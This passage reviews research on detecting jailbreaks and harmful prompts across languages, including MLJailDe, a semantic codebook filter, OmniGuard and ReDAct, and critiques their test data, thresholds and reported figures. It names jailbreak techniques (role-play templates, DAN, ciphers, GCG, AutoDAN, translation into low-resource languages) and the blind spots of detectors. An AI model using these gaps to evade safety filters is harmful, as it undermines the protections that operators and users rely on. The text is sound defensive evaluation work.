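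Jiang and colleagues also used the test set to compare contrastive weights and to measure F1 after each pass through the training data. F1 peaked at 98.5% after pass 11, but two passes later it had dropped to 91.1%, and precision to 84.3%. Comparing these settings on a separate set of labelled prompts would have kept the test independent. Without one, the reported scores are probably somewhat higher than a developer would get on new prompts. The swings between passes also suggest that stopping training at the wrong pass could lower performance more than any design choice except leaving out the translations.

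Replacing DeBERTa with mDeBERTa, its multilingual counterpart, raised F1 to 99.5%. The mDeBERTa version caught all 330 jailbreaks, with three false alarms. This is one result on a small test, but pretraining in many languages seems a simpler way to improve the detector than adding another loss.

### Languages left out of training

Jiang and colleagues then retrained MLJailDe ten times, leaving out one of the ten translated languages each time and testing on that language alone. The average F1 was 97.1%, about the same as with every language included.

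| Language left out | Jailbreaks missed, of 30 | False alarms, of 30 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu, Javanese | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tamil, Malayalam, Marathi, Swahili | 1 | 0 | 98.3% |
| Bengali, Telugu, Gujarati | 2 | 0 | 97% |
| Burmese | 5 | 2 | 87.7% |

Counts in the rows with several languages are for each language. When they left out six languages at once, F1 stayed above 95.8%.

They suggest that Burmese did worst because its grammar and meaning differ so much from those of the other languages. That may be right, since seven of the ten languages are from South Asia and Burmese has no close relative among them. But difference alone doesn't explain the results. Swahili has no close relative in the set either, and Urdu is the only one written in an Arabic-based script, yet both did well.

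The test set is also too small to support much of an explanation. Its 660 items are versions of 60 English prompts in eleven languages. Half are jailbreaks, so each language has only 30, and a single miss lowers recall in that language by 3.3 points. A detector that misses one jailbreak in ten on average would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. Combining the languages only partly helps because they share the same prompts, and a jailbreak that is unusual in Tamil is likely to be unusual in Telugu too.

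The jailbreaks aren't all independent of the training data, either. *JailbreaksOverTime* sampled 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 templates on a website for sharing jailbreaks, favouring popular or fast-rising templates and inserting a different harmful request into each copy. In a random sample of 300 jailbreaks, about 230 would come from those templates.

Jiang and colleagues split their sample at random, so the same template can be in both the training and test data. If the 76 templates were equally common, a template in the test data would have about a 94% chance of also being in the training data. The held-out-language results may therefore mostly show that MLJailDe can recognise a familiar template in an unfamiliar language. This is useful because people reuse templates, but it is easier than recognising a new jailbreak in a new language. Assigning whole templates to either training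 or testing would remove the overlap.

### Intent or style?

The contrastive loss treats all jailbreaks as positives for one another, whatever the request. When an anchor has several positives, the loss is lowest if all of them are equally close to it. A role-play jailbreak about burglary should therefore end up no closer to its Swahili translation than to a Tamil jailbreak about malware.

*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that supervised contrastive loss, used alone, is lowest when every example in a class is at the same point, which is known as class collapse. With two classes, all jailbreaks would be at one point and all harmless prompts at another on the opposite side. Such a representation ignores language, but it also discards everything else about the prompt except its label.

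Collapse may not go that far in practice. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that minimising the loss doesn't always cause it, although models trained with the standard method tend to learn differences within a class early on and then unlearn them. MLJailDe's classifier also uses the vector from before the projection, which may keep more detail. Jiang and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts form distinct groups. They didn't test whether the vectors still distinguish one harmful request from another.

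A detector that only has to block or pass a prompt doesn't need that distinction. But its training labels do need to match what it is meant to block, and in JailbreaksOverTime a plain harmful request doesn't count as a jailbreak. The dataset's harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A model answered each prompt, and an automatic filter flagged about 1,200 of the answers as toxic. The researchers read the prompts behind those answers, found 54 jailbreaks, and left the rest among the harmless examples.

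Some of the remaining flags were false alarms, but others came from harmful requests that used no jailbreak technique. The dataset doesn't label these requests as jailbreaks, which makes sense because it was designed for detecting reusable templates. But a classifier trained on it learns to let harmful requests through if they don't use a template. Jiang and colleagues' phrase "jailbreak intent" therefore means trying to get around a model's safety training, which is narrower than harmful intent.

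The labels may also explain much of GPT-5's apparent weakness. About 6% of the harmless data consists of WildChat prompts that kept the harmless label even though their answers were flagged, so a sample of 30 prompts should include about two. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether a prompt was unsafe, not whether it was a jailbreak. If three of the 30 prompts were plainly harmful requests, flagging them in all eleven languages would produce 33 apparent false alarms, close to the 30 recorded for GPT-5. Reading the 30 prompts could test this explanation.

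MLJailDe may not receive the harmful request in many jailbreaks. It accepts at most 512 tokens, and the prompts in Jiang and colleagues' speed test averaged 1,526. Detectors usually cut off the end of longer prompts, which is where most templates in JailbreaksOverTime put the request. With a long template, MLJailDe would then have only the wrapper to classify. A few very long prompts could be raising the average, so it is unclear how often this happens. High recall on prompts whose request is missing would be clear evidence that MLJailDe detects style.

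Some elements of style also change little in translation. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) extracted keywords from English jailbreaks and often found "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "DAN", the name of a popular role-play character. Translators usually keep such names. Length may be another cue, if jailbreak templates tend to be longer than everyday questions. Such cues would help explain how an encoder pretrained mostly on English could classify every Urdu prompt correctly without any Urdu in its detector training. But they can't be the whole explanation, because they should also have helped MLJailDe when it was trained only on English, and it then caught almost no jailbreaks in other languages.

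A detector can learn to recognise style even when it is trained on labels for harm. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that a word-frequency detector for harmful answers had mostly learned to recognise the style of instructions and tutorials. The detector flagged harmless answers written in that style, while some successful jailbreaks produced stories or descriptions that lacked it.

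Jiang and colleagues also tried an alternative that should preserve more of what a prompt asks for, treating only translations of the same prompt as positives and everything else as negatives. Recall rose to 100%, but they rejected this version because its precision was well below that of the main version. They attribute the lower precision to the lack of comparison between the two classes.

Batch size could be another reason. In a random batch of 64 from this training set, fewer than one prompt in seven would appear with any of its own translations, so unless they built the batches specially, the loss had no translation to pull most prompts toward. Lee and colleagues' analysis suggests combining the two approaches, since a loss that pulls together both examples of the same class and versions of the same example can avoid collapse. For MLJailDe, this would mean keeping all jailbreaks on one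 side while placing translations of the same request closest together.

### Harder tests

Four kinds of test prompt would help show which cue the detector uses. The table gives the expected result if the detector relied entirely on one cue.

| Test prompt | Jailbreak wording | Harm-related words | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Familiar template with a harmless question | Flags | Passes | Passes |
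| Harmful request in a new kind of attack | Passes | Flags if the words are visible | Flags |
| Harmless question about a sensitive subject | Passes | Flags | Passes |

MultiJail already covers the first row in several languages, including Bengali, Javanese and Swahili. If MLJailDe let most of MultiJail's prompts through, that would be consistent with its training labels, but an operator would also need a guard model for ordinary harmful requests.

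New kinds of attack matter because many jailbreaks keep the same harmful intent but change the wording and structure (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026). Hawkins and colleagues tested how well a detector handles new kinds of attack in English by leaving one type of jailbreak out of training at a time. When trained on every type, their detector missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. When tested on held-out types, it missed none of the prompts in two types that closely resembled others in the training data. It missed 8% of ethical appeals, the type least like the rest, in which the user argues that the model has a moral duty to answer.

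Detectors fail much more often when prompts change more. JailbreaksOverTime covers February to December 2023, and a detector trained on its first month went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over the following nine. Retraining the detector weekly on its own predictions kept it accurate on that data, but it caught only 14% of the harmful-answer cases from GCG, an automated method that adds strings of characters to a prompt, and 10% of those from AutoDAN, another automated method. Jiang and colleagues mix all the months together in both training and testing, so their results can't show this kind of decline. A stricter version of their held-out-language test would leave out both a language and an attack type.

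The harmless prompts need to be harder too. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses 50 hard negatives on subjects such as security, chemistry and medicine, alongside 30 plainly harmless prompts. MLJailDe's test has only 30 different harmless prompts. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 74% chance of flagging none of those 30. That error rate is ten times what *JailbreaksOverTime* treats as a realistic target for deployment.

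A jailbreak detector also needs hard negatives that are harmless but written like jailbreaks, which are rare in tests for guard models. Many people with no harmful aim ask a chatbot to play a character, follow elaborate rules or stay inside an invented world. JailbreaksOverTime left out thousands of harmless prompts from online forums, many of them about role-play and world-building, because they didn't represent typical use. Translating a few hundred of those prompts into Jiang and colleagues' ten languages would be an easy way to find out how many MLJailDe wrongly blocks.

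## Can a list of English attacks catch attacks in other languages?

Training MLJailDe required translated examples of both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A simpler approach requires no detector training. The operator keeps a list of known English attacks and blocks any new prompt, in any language, that is close enough in meaning to one of them. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector so that texts can be compared by meaning. Developers train multilingual embedding models to give a sentence and its translations similar vectors.

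*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends this kind of matching partly because it "works language-agnostically". *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The filter caught most attacks in one collection of familiar templates, even after translation. It caught few of the more varied harmful requests and did no better on them in English.

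### How the codebook works

Alanova and colleagues call their list of attacks a semantic codebook. They started with 15,237 English prompts labelled unsafe in a public dataset, prompt-injection-safety, and removed duplicates, malformed text and very short prompts. They ran two guard models on the rest and kept each prompt that at least one model classified as unsafe, which left 13,811 attacks. They then used the embedding model BGE-M3 to turn each attack into a vector of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1, which has to be done only once.

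The score of a new prompt $x$ is its similarity to the closest attack on the list:

$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x)^{\top}c$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prompt's embedding, $C$ is the set of stored attack vectors, and each product is a cosine similarity. The filter blocks the prompt if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, so one close match is enough to block it.

For this to work across languages, translation must barely move an embedding: $f(T(x)) \approx f(x)$. If that holds, the score barely changes either, because

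$$|s(x) - s(T(x))| \le \lVert f(x) - f(T(x)) \rVert$$

Translating a prompt can't change its similarity to any one attack, or its highest similarity to any attack on the list, by more than the distance its vector moves. But two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are still about 0.45 apart, so this guarantee allows a score to change by that much. To guarantee that no score changes by more than 0.05, the cosine similarity between a prompt and its translation would have to be at least 0.99875.

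Typical changes are much smaller than the worst case. On test prompts from prompt-injection-safety, the threshold that keeps false positives between 1% and 2% is 0.79 in English and 0.73 to 0.75 after translation. The English threshold would still miss too many translated attacks, so Alanova and colleagues report recall with a separate threshold for each language. An operator who did the same would have to identify the language of every prompt and collect harmless examples in each language.

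### Familiar templates and varied requests

The researchers tested the filter on four datasets. Two of them, prompt-injection-safety itself and safe-guard-prompt-injection (Safe-Guard below), contain mostly prompt injections and templated jailbreaks. The other two, JBB-Behaviors and Aegis 2.0, contain more varied harmful requests. Google Translate and M2M100, a small open translation model, each translated every prompt into every language, and nobody corrected the translations. The table gives the main results for BGE-M3, with the range over all six translations.

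| Test set | AUROC, English | AUROC, translated | Recall at 1% false positives, English | Recall at 1% false positives, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 0.83 | 0.77–0.81 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Safe-Guard | 0.99 | 0.85–0.88 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.62 | 0.66–0.70 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.59–0.63 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The fall in AUROC on Safe-Guard, from 0.99 to between 0.85 and 0.88, is probably a calculation error. Another of the paper's tables gives 0.98 to 0.99 for the same translations. The appendix also reports 94.7% recall at a 3.6% false positive rate for one Chinese version, which is impossible with the main table's AUROC of 0.884 for that version. All six low values are within 0.002 of the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts passed at a single threshold of 0.70, which is what AUROC equals when it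 is computed from block-or-pass decisions instead of the underlying scores. So translation seems to have hardly affected the ranking of prompts by score on Safe-Guard, although it reduced recall at a 1% false positive rate by 4 to 13 points.

On Aegis 2.0, the filter missed almost all the harmful requests in every language, and its recall was lowest in English. Translation can't explain the misses on the untranslated English prompts, so at least part of the problem must be that the requests differ from the attacks on the list. None of the three embedding models that Alanova and colleagues tried caught more than 7.3% of the Aegis attacks in any language.

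The results on JBB-Behaviors are less clear. The second table gives an English AUROC of 0.72 there instead of 0.62, so translation may have made the ranking slightly worse. The test set's harmless prompts are also hard negatives, which are difficult for a similarity-based filter.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that detectors can fail on unfamiliar attacks even without translation. The study trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, using a benchmark of 18 datasets that appear to include both of the template collections. The probe classified 94.5% of test prompts from prompt-injection-safety correctly when its training data included other prompts from that dataset, but only 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out. Leaving Safe-Guard out of training lowered accuracy on its prompts only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Safe-Guard's attacks evidently resemble those in other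 collections, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector can handle new kinds of attack.

But unfamiliar attacks can't explain the codebook's weak result on prompt-injection-safety, because the list came from that dataset's own training data. At its best balance in English, the filter caught 78.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28.4% of harmless prompts, which amounts to about 75% accuracy on a balanced test. Fomin's probe did far better after training on the dataset, though it may have learned some of the dataset's quirks. More basically, the probe also learned from harmless prompts, while the codebook contains only attacks. If a harmless prompt shares its subject and wording with one of those attacks, the filter has no harmless examples to compare it with.

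Alanova and colleagues didn't test low-resource languages such as Swahili or Zulu, where translation may move the vectors further than it did in Russian, Chinese or Arabic.

### One million prompts at a 1% false positive rate

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, the filter blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, regardless of how many attacks it catches. The table uses the recall that Alanova and colleagues measured for Google's Chinese translations of the Aegis and Safe-Guard prompts.

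| | Attacks like those in Aegis 2.0 | Attacks like those in Safe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5.3% | 87.7% |
| Attacks caught | 53 | 877 |
| Attacks missed | 947 | 123 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmless prompts blocked per attack caught | 188 | 11 |

Even with 87.7% recall, more than nine in ten blocked prompts are harmless. The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use for rare attacks, is

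$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks and FPR is the false positive rate. For half of the blocked prompts to be real attacks in the Safe-Guard case, the filter would have to keep its recall while cutting the false positive rate to about 0.09%.

Abbasi and colleagues applied the formula to detectors that look for signs of hijacking in records of AI agents' tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the mix of harmless sessions changed, so precision depends on the kind of harmless traffic as well as the attack rate.

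A threshold that gives 1% false positives in testing may also give more in use. *Beyond AUROC* covers detectors that use a chat model's internal state. One detector's thresholds were set on a curated dataset to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but they flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. If the codebook's 1% rate rose by similar factors, the codebook would block roughly 23,000 to 54,000 of every million harmless prompts.

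Recalibrating on real users' prompts corrected most of that error but exposed low recall for some attacks. On Llama 2, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.90 for harmful requests translated into Zulu but caught only 3.4% of them at the recalibrated 5% threshold.

### The reported 96.2% reduction

Alanova and colleagues also put their filter in front of three chat models and counted how many attacks succeeded with and without it. They report average reductions of 96.2% on prompt-injection-safety, 50.0% on Safe-Guard, 43.7% on JBB-Behaviors and 18.6% on Aegis 2.0. The 96.2% figure comes from a different setting than the recall of only 20% to 26% on the same dataset, which explains the apparent conflict between them.

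They don't state which threshold produced the reduction, but the appendix gives enough data to work out how many attacks the filter blocked. For one set of Russian translations sent to Qwen3-4B, five attacks succeeded, and these were 62.5% of the prompts that passed the filter, so only eight of the 500 attacks passed. The same calculation gives between 4 and 14 for the other translations where at least one attack succeeded. The filter therefore blocked 97% to 99% of the attacks.

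None of the published settings has recall that high on translated prompts from this dataset. The closest match is an English result in a table on codebook size, where the full codebook caught 98.1% of attacks and flagged 80.1% of harmless prompts. The threshold for that table is also missing. The table's results for translated prompts fall between those listed elsewhere for thresholds of 0.659 and 0.665, so the threshold was probably 0.66, the single value Alanova and colleagues propose for all languages.

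At this setting, the filter caught 70% to 91% of the translated attacks and flagged 29% to 55% of the translated harmless prompts. Reaching 97% recall would require a lower threshold, which can only add false positives. The filter therefore almost certainly blocked a large share of harmless prompts when it achieved the 96.2% reduction, including more than half of them in some languages. At the English false positive rate of 80.1%, it would block about 800,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts in the earlier example.

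The proposed threshold of 0.66 doesn't transfer even between English datasets. With the full codebook, the English false positive rate in the codebook-size tables was 1.8% on Safe-Guard, 11.8% on Aegis 2.0, 55% on JBB-Behaviors and 80.1% on prompt-injection-safety.

The reductions on Safe-Guard are smaller. The filter blocked about 72% of the Russian prompts translated with M2M100, but successful attacks on Qwen3-4B fell by only 53%, from 94 to 44, so the attacks it missed were more likely to work than the ones it caught. Unusual wording may help an attack get past both the filter and the chat model's safety training. If so, recall overstates how much protection the filter adds.

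Some of the underlying counts may also be wrong. Without the filter, GPT-3.5 has exactly the same number of successful attacks for both Russian translations on each of the four datasets, and the same is true of the two Chinese translations. Two translation systems are unlikely to produce eight exact ties, so these rows may contain copying errors.

### Updating the list

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* lists easy updating as another advantage, because the operator can add new attacks without retraining a model. But the score is a maximum, so adding an attack can raise a prompt's score and never lower it. At the same threshold, a longer list blocks every prompt the shorter one did and may block others, including harmless ones.

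On prompt-injection-safety, using the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it raised English recall from 94.8% to 98.1%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 63.2% to 80.1%. An operator would have to recheck the threshold in every supported language after each substantial update.

A detector can also use similarity to known attacks without basing its decision on similarity alone. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes a defence that finds the five known jailbreaks most similar to a new prompt and gives them to a classifier as examples. The classifier can still pass a harmless prompt that resembles an attack, or flag an attack that resembles nothing on the list.

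Alanova and colleagues suggest having a language model review only the prompts that the codebook flags. In the Safe-Guard case, the model would review about 10,900 prompts instead of a million. It could release many of the 9,990 harmless prompts that were flagged, but it would never receive the 123 attacks that the codebook missed, or the 947 missed in the Aegis case.

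## Can harmful intent be read from a model's middle layers?

The codebook used a separate embedding model to place a prompt close to its translation. A chat model's own hidden states also place them close together in the middle layers, so a small classifier attached there might detect harm even in languages it never saw in training. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) builds such a classifier and reports an average accuracy of 86.2% across 53 languages. However, most of its test sets contain almost only harmful prompts. On the other four, the classifier was slightly less accurate than PolyGuard, a separate guard model.

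### Where prompts group by meaning

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the MrGuard team) compared the hidden states of open Llama and Qwen models, layer by layer, on the same requests in several languages. In the early layers, prompts in the same language were close together regardless of what they asked for. In the middle layers, each request was close to its own translations. In the last layers, the prompts separated by language again, which the researchers attribute to the model preparing to answer in a particular language.

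They measured this with the silhouette score, which shows how well a set of points fits the groups assigned to them. For one hidden state $x$, let $a(x)$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b(x)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max(a(x),\,b(x))}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a point is closer to its own group than to any other. Averaging it over all the hidden states in layer $l$ gives the layer's score. Yang and colleagues calculate this twice, once with each request grouped with its translations ($S_l^{\text{meaning}}$) and once with all prompts in the same language grouped together ($S_l^{\text{language}}$). The semantic bottleneck $L^s$ is the layer with the largest gap between the two:

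$$L^s = \arg\max_{l}\left(S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}}\right)$$

In an invented example, two requests, one about burglary and one about malware, are each written in English, Swahili and Bengali. The English burglary request is a distance of 0.1 from its Swahili translation, 0.3 from its Bengali translation and 0.5 from every version of the malware request.

| Grouping | Average distance within its group | Average distance to the nearest other group | Silhouette score |
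|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning | (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6 |
| By language | 0.5 | (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 | (0.3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.4 |

The gap for this prompt is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, which is large partly because there are only two requests. With 100 requests at the same distances, the close translation would be only one of 100 prompts in the Swahili group, so the language score would be near 0 and the gap about 0.6.

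The bottleneck is at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (44% depth) and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (68%). In the five other models, it falls between those two relative depths. It is at layer 29 in both Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, and Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64, so an operator would have to locate it separately for each model, although Yang and colleagues conclude that its position scales with the number of layers. The pattern doesn't depend on one translator, since it also appeared in Llama when the translations came from Google Translate or NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, instead of GPT-4o.

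The formula has no term for harm, so the layer it finds, where translations lie together, may not be the one that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Yang and colleagues plotted that separation with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In Llama's middle layers, harmful prompts in English and Swahili formed one cluster and harmless prompts in both languages formed another. In layers near the input and output, English and Swahili were far apart, but each still had a visible boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

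So a detector for a single language could work at many layers. But a boundary learned in English is more likely to work for Swahili in the middle layers than in other layers. The plots are only suggestive, because t-SNE can distort distances.

The best layer also depends on what the detector looks for. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that English-trained probes worked best in early-to-middle layers on easy negatives but in much later layers on hard ones. Yang and colleagues place the bottleneck in Qwen3-8B at layer 21 of 36. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes on the same model for a related task, detecting whether an AI agent had encountered injected instructions. The probes transferred best between English and Chinese, in both directions, in layers 23 to 26, shortly after that bottleneck.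 At layer 25, an English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese.

However, transfer from English to Chinese alone peaked at layer 2, where prompts should still group by language. The Chinese test kept the structure of the English tasks and injections, so the probe may have used that structure instead of meaning. The researchers also picked layer 25 for its transfer scores, which biases its AUROC somewhat upward.

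### How OmniGuard chooses a layer

Verma and colleagues built their classifier, OmniGuard, on Llama-3.3-70B:

1. They took ordinary sentences in 53 languages from Flores200, a public translation dataset. They also encoded the English sentences in 20 ciphers, such as shifting every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet.
2. They ran each sentence through Llama and averaged the hidden states of its tokens, which gave one vector per sentence at each layer.
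3. They calculated a "universality score", or U-Score, for each layer and picked the layer with the highest, number 57 of 81.
4. They drew 2,800 English prompts from the first Aegis safety dataset, balanced between harmful and harmless, and translated them.
5. They trained a small neural network to label the prompts from their vectors at layer 57, without changing Llama itself.

For $N$ English sentences with vectors $e_i$ and translations with vectors $l_i$, the U-Score is

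$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i,l_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,l_j)$$

The U-Score is the average cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation, minus the average between a sentence and the translation of a different sentence. The subtraction is needed because all the vectors in a layer may point in roughly the same direction, which would give even unrelated sentences a high similarity. If translations average 0.90 and unrelated pairs 0.85, the U-Score is only 0.05.

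The U-Score compares only sentences in different languages, whereas Yang and colleagues' bottleneck formula also compares sentences in the same language. Suppose English sentences have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, 0.4 to their own Swahili translations and 0.1 to other Swahili sentences. The U-Score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, yet each English sentence is closer to the other English sentences than to its own translation. A layer could therefore have a good U-Score while its prompts still group by language, which the language term in the bottleneck formula would penalise.

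To check their choice of layer 57, Verma and colleagues trained classifiers at three other layers. Average accuracy on four toxicity datasets was 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. These datasets contain many harmless examples, so a classifier couldn't do well by flagging everything. The result supports using a layer away from either end, but it doesn't show that the U-Score finds the best one, because the comparison included no other layers near 57.

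OmniGuard's training data covered eight of the ciphers and 29 of the 53 natural languages, including Swahili, Bengali, Javanese and Maori. The 86.2% average therefore includes both those 29 languages and 24 others, such as Zulu, Amharic and Lao, for which there were no safety examples in training.

### OmniGuard's accuracy

The table compares OmniGuard with five guard models. AegisGuard is from NVIDIA, and its "defensive" version is the stricter of two. DuoGuard is a small multilingual model with about a billion parameters.

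| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard, defensive | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| DuoGuard | 71.4% | 46.3% | 15.8% |

OmniGuard's accuracy drops by less than 3 points from high- to low-resource languages, while PolyGuard's drops by 15. But the overall average of 86.2% implies that 13 languages count as high-resource and 40 as low-resource. The 53 languages include Dutch, Korean, Swedish, Czech, Greek and Danish, so the low-resource group must contain several languages with plenty of text. The group's average could hide much lower accuracy in Zulu or Maori.

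With the same split, PolyGuard averages about 83% over the natural languages, 3 points behind OmniGuard. The abstract of *OMNIGUARD* claims a gain of 11.57% over the strongest baseline. That figure matches OmniGuard's lead over PolyGuard across all 13 text benchmarks, 85.5% to 74.0%, and seven of those benchmarks include the ciphers. The defensive AegisGuard averages 80.4% on the same 13, so OmniGuard's lead over the strongest baseline is about 5 points.

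A bigger problem is the shortage of harmless prompts. One baseline, a classifier from the HarmBench project, scored between 0% and 0.2% on nine of the benchmarks and between 39% and 50% on the other four. A detector that never flagged anything would get similar scores if the nine contained almost only harmful prompts and the four were mixed. If so, accuracy on the nine, which include MultiJail, is essentially recall, and a detector could score well by flagging everything. OmniGuard's recall was 87% to 95%.

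PolyGuard beat OmniGuard by 1 to 3 points on each of the four mixed benchmarks. Two of these are translated collections of online comments, on which OmniGuard's accuracy averaged about 76%. Verma and colleagues do not report false positive rates, so the rate at which OmniGuard flagged harmless comments can only be estimated roughly. If about half the comments are harmless and OmniGuard caught 88% of the harmful ones, it would have flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. Some of these apparent errors may arise because the labels mark toxic language, not requests for dangerous help.

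The cipher results are just as hard to interpret. AegisGuard's 83% may mean that it can decode the ciphers or that it classifies unreadable text as unsafe. OmniGuard may also have learned to classify unreadable text as unsafe, since the U-Score was far lower for ciphers than for natural languages.

For a fairer comparison, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard and DuoGuard on the same 37 languages and ciphers as OmniGuard, then tested all three on the rest. OmniGuard averaged 81.9%, PolyGuard 75.1% and DuoGuard 37.1%. A third of the test set's languages and ciphers were ciphers, so OmniGuard probably scored above 81.9% on the natural languages. But its lead again came from the benchmarks made up almost entirely of harmful prompts. PolyGuard was about a point ahead on the two benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless prompts.

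### Swahili and the limits of understanding

Yang and colleagues test transfer more strictly, because they trained their classifier on safety examples in only English, Chinese and Korean. The classifier is a small neural network that turns the hidden state at the semantic bottleneck into a single score indicating whether the input is harmful. It has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the chat model, and they later use its output in safety training.

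They tested it on Swahili prompts using Qwen2.5 models and compared its accuracy with each model's Swahili score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Accuracy rose with the MMLU score and then levelled off. They show the individual accuracies only as points on a graph, with this curve fitted to them:

$$\text{accuracy} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\cdot\,\text{MMLU}}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the ceiling on accuracy, and each equal gain in MMLU score closes the same share of the remaining gap. As a made-up example, suppose the ceiling is 95% and accuracy rises from 75% to 85% as the MMLU score goes from 30 to 40. The gap has halved from 20 points to 10, so another 10 points of MMLU would raise accuracy to 90%. Better Swahili should therefore help a weak model much more than a strong one.

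The curve accounts for 98.8% of the variation in Swahili accuracy ($R^2 = 0.988$). This figure measures how closely the points follow the curve, not the classifier's accuracy. The appendix lists six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the researchers probably fitted three adjustable constants to only six points. With so few points, many other curves that rise and flatten would fit about as well. Further fits, for Thai and for Qwen3, had an average $R^2$ of about 0.90.

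The models also belong to one family, and its larger versions tend to be better at most tasks. The classifier might improve because the model is better at Swahili or because its representations are better in every language. Plotting English accuracy for the same models would help separate these explanations.

A classifier that uses only a model's hidden states can't recover information the model has lost. If a harmful and a harmless Swahili prompt produce the same vector, the classifier has to give both the same label. A guard model that reads the prompt text directly doesn't have this limit, though it has others.

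MMLU is only a rough guide to where the limit lies, because a model may need less Swahili to recognise a dangerous request than to answer exam questions. Verma and colleagues compared OmniGuard's accuracy in each language with Llama's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The two generally rose together, but in some languages OmniGuard was fairly accurate even when Llama was close to chance. A few recognisable words may have been enough for OmniGuard to classify a prompt, or the hidden states may contain more information than Llama can express in an answer. OmniGuard could also have scored well on benchmarks full of harmful prompts if it simply flagged unfamiliar text.

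The limit matters less where the model understands too little to give harmful help, and the greater danger is a request that it only partly understands. Verma and colleagues observe that OmniGuard tends to work well in the languages where Llama is more coherent, and so more open to attack.

Detection is also weaker when the model has to infer the harm. Yang and colleagues found that their approach was less effective on emoji prompts that take several steps of reasoning to interpret. A chat model might work out the meaning while writing its answer, after the classifier has already judged the prompt.

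### Separating the request from its framing

Many jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change only how the user frames it, for instance as a film scene or a security audit. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to separate the goal from its framing inside the model. ICLR 2026 lists the paper as *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks*.

They began with existing harmful and harmless prompts and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each in two ways, either giving the same goal a new framing or putting a new goal in the same framing. This produced 6,269 prompts, with about 87,000 pairs that share a goal and 89,000 that share a framing. ReDAct, a small network attached to one layer of an unchanged chat model, then learns to turn each hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector. Its main training objective is

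$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$$

The contrastive term pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing. The second term penalises overlap between a prompt's two vectors. The third requires that a decoder can rebuild the original hidden state from the two vectors, so that ReDAct keeps useful information.

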